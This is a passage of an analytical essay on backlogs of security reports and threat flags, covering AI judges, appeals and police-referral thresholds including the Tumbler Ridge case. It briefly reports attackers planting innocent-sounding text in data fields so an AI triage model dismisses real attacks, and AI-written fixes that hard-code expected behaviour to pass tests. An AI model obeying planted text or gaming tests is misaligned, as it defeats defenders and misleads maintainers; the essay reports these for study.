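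A Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it. They spent an average of about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The manual checks took between one and seven hours per report, depending on whether one researcher or all seven worked for those two days. This saved the maintainers those hours. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

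By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. The other 41 fixes were still waiting, so here too part of the backlog had moved to the release stage. A Netty maintainer told the organisers that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

Microsoft had a similar result with the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 59 checked findings led to 38 fixes that the kernel's developers accepted, a rate of 64%. Both rates are far above the 12% in Anthropic's programme, where nearly two-thirds of reports had no outside review.

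Checking and suggested fixes probably explain some of that gap, but the six projects were not typical. All had already received support from a GitHub security fund. They also got an average of 16 or 17 reports each, from a team that was in touch with them, while Anthropic was writing to 680 projects. Microsoft would need many more researchers to work this way across thousands of projects. It also discarded most of its raw findings before any maintainer saw them, and it is unknown how many of those were real flaws.

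### Who should pay

Charging the finder is appealing when the finder is a large company, because the company decides how much code to scan. If it also had to pay for validation and a draft fix, it would have a reason to scan no more than it could check. Anthropic pays part of this cost by hiring six security firms, and Microsoft did so with its seven researchers.

A general rule would be harder to defend. Attackers run the same kind of scan and report nothing, so the rule would burden only people who try to help. Some of them would stop looking or keep their findings quiet. Like a deposit, the rule would also shut out people who stumble on a single flaw. The duty therefore suits companies that scan hundreds of projects better than individual reporters.

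The alternative is to charge the users, who benefit whether or not anyone is scanning. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The paper cites an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Yet most users pay nothing, because each can rely on others to maintain the code. Funding is also uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which also looks after widely used programs, took in $2.4 million.

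Groups of companies have begun to share the cost. Athena, a coalition of two dozen firms led by the software company Chainguard, collects findings, removes duplicates and sends them to maintainers in batches. By June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation's Akrites offers a shared incident response team. Sharing the work should at least stop several companies from paying to check the same flaw, though maintainers still have to review the patches a coalition writes.

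Grants are the most direct way to pay for people. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a $12.5 million grant from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies build the tools that find flaws and also depend on open-source code, so they are paying both as finders and as users. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the grant would pay for about 60 engineers for a year.

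Much of the other support is credits for the donors' own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* adds $5.5 million in a mix of funding and Microsoft cloud credits. Credits can help a project draft patches, but they can't pay a maintainer's salary, and a project that spends them on scanning will add to its own queue.

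### What money cannot buy quickly

Part of the March grant went through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation initiative that funds open-source security. It now pays for 26 "security engineers in residence", who work inside 11 open-source communities, including those around Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. They check findings, help to write fixes and handle surges of reports. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, named after the engineers, projects from two-week surveys that they will validate, triage or repair about 7,300 findings in six months. That is about two findings per engineer per working day, which suggests that they sort far more findings than they repair.

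The main objection to this view is that a project can use a grant to hire an engineer within weeks, but the new engineer won't have years of familiarity with the program. Maintainers need that familiarity to know whether a fix will break another feature or whether a strange behaviour was intended. Newcomers learn this largely from existing maintainers, who have less time for their own work while they teach. Projects also can't safely let every new hire change their official code, because attackers try to plant malicious code in popular projects. When the Linux Foundation announced its grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that money alone would not solve the problem, but he was hopeful about the practical help with triage that it could pay for.

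The pilot gives that hope some support. Microsoft's researchers were outsiders to all six projects, yet in a couple of days on each they produced reports that maintainers could mostly act on. Outsiders can evidently reproduce a flaw, remove duplicates and suggest a fix without long experience of the code. But the maintainers still had to accept the fix and prepare a release, and cases began to be delayed again at that stage. Grants are therefore likely to shorten the queue for verification well before the queue for repair. Paying existing maintainers to give up other jobs might work faster than hiring strangers, if the maintainers want to do so.

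The balance between judging and repair also varies between projects. Ulises Gascón of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript software, says the fix is rarely the hard part and that deciding whether a report is valid and in scope takes more effort. That is close to curl's experience and the opposite of Netty's. A funder who pays only for reviewers or only for programmers will help some projects but miss the bottleneck in others.

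New staff can also add to the backlog of reports they were hired to clear, because Alpha-Omega's engineers look for flaws as well as dealing with reports. In the community around the programming languages Erlang and Elixir, where the programme pays for scanning, CVE records rose from one in January to 80 in August. Users are better off knowing about these flaws, but somebody has to deal with each one. The foundation behind that work says it needs sustained funding. The engineers' contracts began in May and ran for six months, with one renewal for another six so far, so an engineer could leave soon after getting to know the code.

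## The view that machines should do the judging

Supporters of machine judging want to automate verdicts because hiring and training reviewers takes months, while a scanner can double its output overnight. They argue that if a language model can write a bug report in minutes, it can also read one in minutes, and its operator can run as many copies as there are reports. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports median times of one to six seconds for a model to judge a security alert.

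*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined bug reports to open-source projects and found that maintainers had reached no clear verdict on 62% of those that AI had discovered. Among the AI-assisted reports that maintainers had judged, a growing share proved valid, so rejecting such reports unread would discard real findings.

How much of this work a machine can do depends on the question. It can test some claims directly, such as whether a crash happens again, whether a cited paper exists or whether an image matches one already on file. Other questions require judgement, such as whether the crash matters to users, who is at fault for an accident and what remedy would be fair. The CNCF advises maintainers to have a model compare each report with the project's threat model and then try to reproduce the flaw. If AI also drafts the fix, the developer who submits it remains accountable.

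### Checks that a machine can run

Machines do well when a report comes with evidence. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested three AI judges on crashes in the core of Windows. The researchers used 30 valid reports and 30 in which they had replaced the correct explanation with a false one, for example by blaming a different defect in the same file. Each judge assessed each report nine times. All three accepted every valid report. In 270 assessments of false explanations, GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted none, Claude Opus 5 accepted four, and a judge that worked as an agent accepted five. The judges also recognised the duplicates they were tested on.

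These results would save a maintainer a lot of reading, but the false reports still described real crashes. Curl's most time-consuming reports differ from these in that they correctly explain a crash that may or may not be dangerous.

Many reports also include nothing that a machine judge could run. *Ulysses* (2026) sampled published security advisories and estimated that about half had no proof that the flaw was exploitable. In those cases, a machine judge must build the proof itself. If it fails, the flaw may not exist, or the machine may not have been good enough to exploit it.

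Patches are easier to test, because a machine can apply the fix, try the exploit again and run the project's own tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes such tests "plausible", since it may only hide the symptom, for instance by removing an important function. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), each of the 23 AI-written patches blocked its exploit, and the exploit worked again when the researchers removed the patch. However, 12 of the 23 patches were for practice programs, and blocking one exploit is a weak test of a patch.

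*Vul4Py* (2026) applied a stricter standard. Of 119 AI-written patches that blocked an exploit, 15 broke the project's tests. Another six passed both checks but missed conditions that the developers' fix covered. That left 98, or 82%. *EviACT* (2026) reports a similar share for general bug fixes. Two researchers examined 100 AI fixes that had passed every test and judged 78 correct. Twelve merely satisfied the tests, some by hard-coding the expected behaviour, and the researchers could not decide about the other ten. Automatic tests can remove many bad patches before a maintainer sees them, but about one in five of those that remain may still be wrong or doubtful, and the maintainer has to read them all to find out which.

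### Sorting alerts without losing the real ones

Studies of AI triage often report how many false alarms a model removes. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), adding a language model to a code scanner cut false alarms from 225 to 20 and average triage time by 91%. Studies that report such figures should also report how many true alarms the model removed.

An overall accuracy score can hide that number. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 sorted one set of network alerts with 98% accuracy and another with 97.1%. The second set had only 35 alerts. Five were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. A program that dismissed all 35 alerts would have scored 86%.

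Canale measured both kinds of error in a simulated company network. The language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, along with 31–44% of the attacks. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. After such a model has sorted them, about 99 false alarms and six attacks remain, leaving the team about a tenth as many alerts to read. Whether the model helps depends on what the team would have done without it. If the team had time for only 105 alerts and picked them at random, it would have found about one attack. A team that could read all 1,000 would save time by using the model but miss four attacks.

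Attackers can make the losses worse. When Canale's simulated attackers wrote innocent explanations into the data fields they controlled, the model dismissed more of their attacks. Bug reports and complaints carry the same risk, because the person who writes them often benefits from the verdict.

To fix this, Canale restricted what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts, and the model could close other alerts only when its confidence was very high. With Gemini 4 as the judge, the whole system then found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Four in five of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model wrongly closed none of the remaining 25. In three new simulations, it wrongly closed four attacks. The system found only 17% of attacks when they were of types its designers had not tuned it for,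 though much of that drop may have occurred before alerts reached the model.

### How serious is it?

After confirming a flaw, someone has to rate its severity. The industry's usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and divides into levels such as low, medium and high. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight language models 240 bug bounty reports whose severity the reporter and the vendor had already agreed. The best model chose the right level for just under half of them. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39%. Extra training on past reports raised the best result to 56%.

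The models mostly erred by rating reports as too severe. Every model overrated at least 45% of the reports, however the researchers prompted it. When given an example to follow, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, whereas a low score requires that no such route exist, which reports seldom establish. Reporters also tend to describe the worst that could happen, because rewards usually increase with severity. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) likewise found that models rated vulnerabilities as too urgent more often than not urgent enough. If a team relied on such ratings, almost every report in its queue would look urgent.

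The eight models are old (GPT-4o was among the better ones), and newer models should do better, but they can still be misled by a report's wording. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. A more recent model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate claims from observed effects, the same model scored the flaw 4.2.

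Newer models can also understate how serious a flaw is. In the Windows study, all 47 wrong answers about impact mistook a flaw that gives an attacker greater control of the machine for one that only leaks information. Human ratings are an uncertain standard too. Feng and colleagues closely examined four reports and found that two published severity ratings disagreed on three of them.

Tests on public reports may also overstate a judge's accuracy. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 disclosed reports from HackerOne, of which 86% were valid. The curl project confirmed fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 as vulnerabilities. A model that accepts nearly every report would look accurate on the public collection but would not help curl filter its reports.

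### The TASTE test

Some decisions can't be checked by reproducing a crash or scored on an agreed scale. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

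The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was narrowly better than chance and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of carrying out tasks autonomously, so skill at such tasks does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

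The test gives the human experts some advantages. Unlike the models, they had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The 92 pairs were also unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. An institution that replaced a single hurried expert with a model might therefore lose less than the gap between 60% and 77% suggests.

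Still, some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so better methods could narrow the gap.

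Models do much better when they can test their choices. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 20 models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight problems in AI development, while a separate program wrote the code. They used the result of each experiment to design the next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Whoever judges reports of harm often gets no such feedback. A regulator that wrongly closes a complaint, for example, may never learn of the mistake.

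The way an institution phrases the question can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised 5% of the unsound proposals and all of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals and 74% of the sound ones. Whoever writes the prompt is deciding how many sound proposals to reject to stop unsound ones, and a person should make that choice openly.

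### When the judge repeats the detector's mistakes

Critics object that a judge built on the same model as the detector may be wrong about the same cases. If each makes a mistake on a fraction p of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both are wrong on p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. If p is 10% and the mistakes are uncorrelated, adding the judge cuts uncaught errors from 10% of cases to 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts them only to 5.5%, and if the mistakes always coincide, it doesn't reduce them at all.

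Asking the same model again is a weak safeguard. In the Windows study, the two judges that answered in a single step gave each report the same impact class in all three rounds, including when they were wrong.

Using a second judge from another company may not help enough either. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged whether questions in astronomy had been largely resolved. Two leading models from different vendors gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with a professional team. This is only indirect evidence that the models share errors, because the professionals agreed just as poorly with a second human rater and the right labels were in doubt.

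Defenders of machine judges can reply that a second judge needs different evidence more than it needs a different developer. Running an exploit or looking up a citation in a library catalogue gives a result that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. This reply works for questions of fact, but not for questions of fault or fairness, where a second model has only the same text to read.

### Human sign-off

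Many institutions would keep a person in charge of the final decision, but a reviewer who must approve 1,000 machine verdicts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The ImageMagick maintainer in GitHub's pilot used to need at least half an hour to read and understand one security report. At that pace, the reviewer could get through at most 16 a day and would have to approve the other 984 without properly checking them. Even with more time, someone who has agreed with the machine hundreds of times in a row will probably stop looking hard for mistakes.

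The same person would be more useful judging a small sample thoroughly without seeing the machine's verdicts. The sample has to include dismissed reports, and even then it can mislead when real harm is rare. If 1% of reports are true, a machine that dismissed everything would be wrong only 1% of the time, and a random sample of 300 dismissals would contain about three mistakes. To find out whether a machine misses real cases, the institution can add reports it already knows to be true to the queue and count how many the machine dismisses. Canale's rule is another safeguard because it sends the most serious alerts to people before the model can close them.

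### Reasons and appeals

People affected by a verdict are owed an explanation and a chance to contest it. A reporter can't learn what to correct from a bare "invalid". *IssueLighter* (2026) criticises earlier tools for giving verdicts without reasons, because maintainers need to know why a report is invalid before they can answer the person who sent it.

Language models can give any number of reasons for their verdicts, and those reasons can expose bad judgements that a reader would miss from the verdicts alone. In the TASTE study, the models' justifications showed that some models were using crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher usually liked. In the Windows study, the agent defended each false explanation it accepted by citing a real defect other than the one the report blamed.

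In the EU, the Digital Services Act, the main law on online platforms, gives users a right to such explanations. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they may not decide them by automation alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

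This right makes human capacity matter again. The body in the earlier example receives 120 reports a day and has staff to settle 100. Suppose a machine now gives the first verdict, people appeal against 6% of its verdicts, and an appeal takes as long as an ordinary report.

| | People judge every report | Machine judges, same intake | Machine judges, larger intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | 120 | 120 | 2,000 |
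| Cases for staff per day | 120 | about 7 | 120 |
| Staff capacity per day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Daily growth of the backlog | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the number of reports stays the same, the machine solves the problem. But when verdicts take little staff time, there is one less reason to limit scanning, and at 2,000 reports a day a new backlog forms, made up of appeals. If appeals take twice as long because staff must study the machine's reasons as well as the user's reply, staff can settle only 50 a day and the backlog grows by 70 a day.

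The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the machine's accuracy. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, so 100 of its 2,000 daily verdicts are wrong, and half of the people wronged appeal. Another 70 appeals contest correct verdicts. Careful reviewers will then reverse 50 of 120 decisions, or 42%, even though only 5% of all the verdicts were wrong. The other 50 wrong verdicts stand each day because nobody contested them. Some could not have been contested, since the target of an attack does not hear about an alert that a machine dismissed.

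If 6% of verdicts are appealed, staff who can settle 100 appeals a day can keep up with about 1,670 machine verdicts a day. The body can raise that limit by making fewer mistakes or explaining its decisions better. Making appeals harder to file would also raise it, but would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

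## The view that institutions should act on less proof

People who favour acting on less proof argue that institutions often keep checking, or do nothing, after they know enough to act. If a flagged user may be planning a murder, people can die while an institution waits for near certainty, and every extra hour of checking lengthens the queue. Proponents would lower the threshold for acting, which is how probable or how grave a harm must look before an institution takes a given step. Decision theory offers a way to calculate what that threshold should be.

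### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged threat is real. An institution can make two mistakes. Acting against a harmless person has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"), and failing to act on a real threat has another, C_FN (for "false negative"). If the institution acts, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p)C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pC_FN. Acting is better when pC_FN is larger than (1 − p)C_FP, which rearranges to:

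p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a real threat is as bad as wrongly referring someone to the police, the institution should act when the probability of a threat is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful referral, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.1%. Of every 1,000 people referred at a risk of exactly 0.1%, about 999 would pose no threat.

This version of the rule assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting prevents only a share e of attacks, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + eC_FN). In the last example, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if police could stop only one attack in ten.

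The figure of 999 is invented, and people could dispute any real one. Someone who wants more referrals can always argue for a higher figure by imagining a worse attack. The rule shows what a given threshold implies about the harm from each kind of error, but people still have to agree on how large those harms are.

### When capacity sets the threshold

In the earlier example of ten million chats, 0.9% of the detector's roughly 10,090 flags were right, nine times the 0.1% threshold. If reviewers could not tell which flags were more likely to be right, the cost rule would have them refer every flagged user to the police.

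No police force could properly investigate 10,000 extra people. Suppose it can investigate 200. The company should then rank the flags by probability and refer the top 200. If the 200th flag has a 20% chance of being real, the threshold in practice is 20%, or 200 times the cost rule's threshold.

The simple rule is wrong because it leaves out the case that each referral displaces. Suppose a wrongful referral does one unit of harm and a miss does 999. If the 200th case has a 20% chance of being a real threat, referring it has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 999 − 0.8 × 1, or 199 units. Referring a weaker case instead would forfeit those 199 units and risk one unit of harm to a harmless person. A wrongful referral therefore loses 200 units rather than one, which raises the threshold to 200/1,000, or 20%.

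Once the police are fully occupied, giving more weight to a miss changes little. If a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful referral, the cost rule would lower the threshold to 0.01%, but the same 200 people would be referred. Sending all 10,090 flags would make matters worse, because police who picked 200 of them at random would find about two real threats, while the top 200 would contain at least 40. Only adding investigators can safely lower the threshold that applies in practice, though better ranking would help the existing ones find more threats.

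The limit applies only to steps that need staff who are in short supply. Software can end any number of chats or lock any number of accounts. When police have time to spare, capacity is no reason to set the threshold higher than the cost rule suggests.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known dispute over such a threshold concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected the future attacker's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

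According to The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). About 25 people were injured (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*). OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed the account.

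The detector caught the first account, about twelve people read the conversations, and the company reached a decision and carried it out, so neither a backlog nor a shortage of reviewers caused this failure. The decision depended on the threshold, particularly the word "imminent". The attack came eight months later, so in June it may not have been imminent. The cost rule does not require an attack to be imminent. A distant attack is as deadly as a near one, although a plan may fade with time and investigators have longer to look into it.

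OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. At least some of the changes seem to predate the shooting, since the letter says they were made over several months. The letter doesn't mention any search through earlier bans. A lower threshold affects closed cases only if someone reopens them, which takes up the same reviewers' time.

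Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI could have warned the police, but nobody can know what they would have found or done. One terrible case is also not enough to decide where the threshold for alerting the police should be. That would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without a referral, and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone.

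The best argument for a lower threshold is that police can combine a chat with other information. Suppose a conversation alone suggests a 1% risk. Police then learn that the user has weapons and has threatened people before, a combination 20 times as common among real attackers as among harmless users. The risk rises to about 17%. A company that waits until the chat is convincing by itself will never learn this. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI itself argues in its legal filings that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

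### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made at least 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day worldwide. Rijo points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved or say how many referrals led to charges. Without figures from earlier quarters, outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria have changed the threshold for referral. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US child-protection tip line for the first half of the year, far more than the number of referrals to law enforcement.

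OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

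OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027. Further editions are due every six months. The company has promised "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Those figures would be less useful for judging the threshold than the share of referrals that police judged credible and the number of violent acts by users whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

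Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases about six weeks apart. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic contacted San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him.

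In the second case, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the messages, staff read them and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. Both users had named a target and a weapon, so their cases were probably clearer than the one OpenAI's staff debated in June 2025. Brinsa objects that Anthropic does not explain in its policies who makes such decisions, how quickly or at what threshold, but does not argue that it should have left the woman unreported.

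### What a wrong referral costs

A referral can bring armed police to a harmless user's door or put the user in a cell for weeks. A visit from police who expect a gunman is dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Even if the police later drop the case, neighbours or an employer may still remember it. C_FP is not larger than the harm of a massacre, but it is far more than the minor inconvenience that a ratio of 999 to one may suggest.

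Chats are also weak evidence of what someone will do. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, make bad jokes and describe thoughts that frighten them. A reviewer can read the surrounding conversation but can't see the user or ask a friend what the user meant. If police receive only the user's messages, as the Brazilian lawyer alleges, they may not be able to tell whether the user was answering a question or continuing a story.

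Some critics would reject a very low threshold even if it reduced total harm. A rule based on total harm allows any number of wrongful referrals if they prevent enough deaths. But each harmless person can fairly ask why a 0.1% chance that they are dangerous should bring the police to their home. Criminal law normally requires some reason to suspect a particular individual, and at 0.1% the main reason may be that the person resembles a category of user. People with intrusive violent thoughts would fall into that category more often than others.

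Supporters can reply that victims are individuals too, and that a referral is a request to look into someone, not a conviction. That reply is persuasive if the police begin with a phone call or a records check, but much less so if they begin with an arrest. A company that refers a user has little control over what the police do next.

The privacy objection concerns far more people, including users who are never referred. To find a few real threats, a company has to scan everyone's chats and have staff read thousands of harmless ones. If users expect staff to pass their words to the police, some will stop confiding in chatbots. They may include people with violent or suicidal thoughts whom a chatbot could have directed to help. A lower threshold might therefore prevent some attacks and make others more likely, and nobody knows how large either effect is.

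Since Tumbler Ridge, a missed threat can bring a company dozens of lawsuits, while the harm of a wrongful referral falls mostly on the user. A company that considered only its own losses when deciding whom to refer would refer too many people.

### The courts and Bill C-34

By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Seven came from victims' families and 30 from other plaintiffs, including staff and students at the school. The plaintiffs argue that the company was negligent in not warning the police. An influential American test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, closely resembles the cost rule. It requires a precaution when the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's severity.

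Eby blamed the 30 newer lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued the company (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

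Outsiders may soon be able to judge the original decision. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the chats made public. But readers will know that a shooting followed, so they will find it hard to judge the messages as OpenAI's staff had to in June 2025.

Canada's government has proposed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies and other online services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is looser than OpenAI's because the risk need not be imminent. However, the bill says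 only that services "should" notify the police in the circumstances the Commission describes, and it does not require them to search proactively for harmful content.

The bill would also require chatbot companies to tell the Commission what criteria, if any, they use for notifying the police and how often they notify them. Those figures would provide part of the missing baseline. The public version would omit the circumstances of each notification and anything else that could prejudice a criminal investigation.

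Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that the bill would expose conversations to police review, because chatbots would have to refer threatening or suicidal conversations to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. The bill's wording is narrower. The clause requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service staffed by people, but it does not require the company to pass on what the user wrote. The disclosure rules are a better reason for concern, because a company that must publish its number of referrals may make more of them to look responsible.

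The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when writing the guidelines. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights at stake. That protection restrains the state, so it may not cover a user whose chatbot provider voluntarily shares a conversation. This distinction between state and company action weakens as official guidelines put more pressure on companies to share conversations.

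In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a commission that does not yet exist. A parliamentary committee has one more day of public testimony and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Smaller steps that can be undone

An institution can take mild steps on weak evidence and keep severe ones, such as calling the police, for strong evidence. The cost rule supports this because steps differ in how much harm they do when wrong and in what share of attacks they prevent when right. The table uses invented figures and counts an attack as 1,000 units of harm. Each step adds to the ones above it.

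| Step | Harm if the user is no threat | Extra attacks prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the chat and show a helpline | 0.1 units | 2% | 0.5% |
| Pause the account until someone reviews it | 1 unit | 2% | 5% |
| Refer the user to the police | 100 units | 40% | 20% |

With these figures, a user whose chats suggest a 2% risk should see a helpline but keep their account. Using a 0.5% threshold for every step would get many harmless people reported to the police, while using 20% would keep the helpline from most people who might need it.

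OpenAI has begun to add steps of this kind. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Users can appeal bans, which makes a ban easier to undo than a referral.

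Bill C-34 applies the same idea to sexual material involving children and intimate images shared without consent. A social media company that finds content it has reasonable grounds to *suspect* is in either category must normally hide it within 24 hours. If a user flags such content, the company must hide it within the same period unless the flag is frivolous or a duplicate. The person who posted it and anyone who flagged it can then give their side. To keep it hidden, the company needs reasonable grounds to *believe* that it is in a banned category, which is a higher standard. Either side can ask the company to reconsider. Acting first makes sense here because an abusive picture may spread beyond anyone's control during a long inquiry, and the company can restore a picture that turns out to be harmless.

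The Tumbler Ridge case shows a weakness in such measures. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the user, a step between a warning and a call to the police. The user then opened another account, which OpenAI did not find until after the killings. A measure that a determined person can evade so easily prevents few attacks, and a company that relies on it may wrongly think it has dealt with the danger.

Temporary measures also depend on someone reviewing them. With the year-old backlog in the earlier example, a newly paused account would stay locked for 73 days before anyone reviewed it, which is a long punishment for a harmless user. The company could let every pause lapse after a week, but that would also restore the accounts of dangerous users whom nobody had reviewed yet.

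## The view that most reports need no verdict

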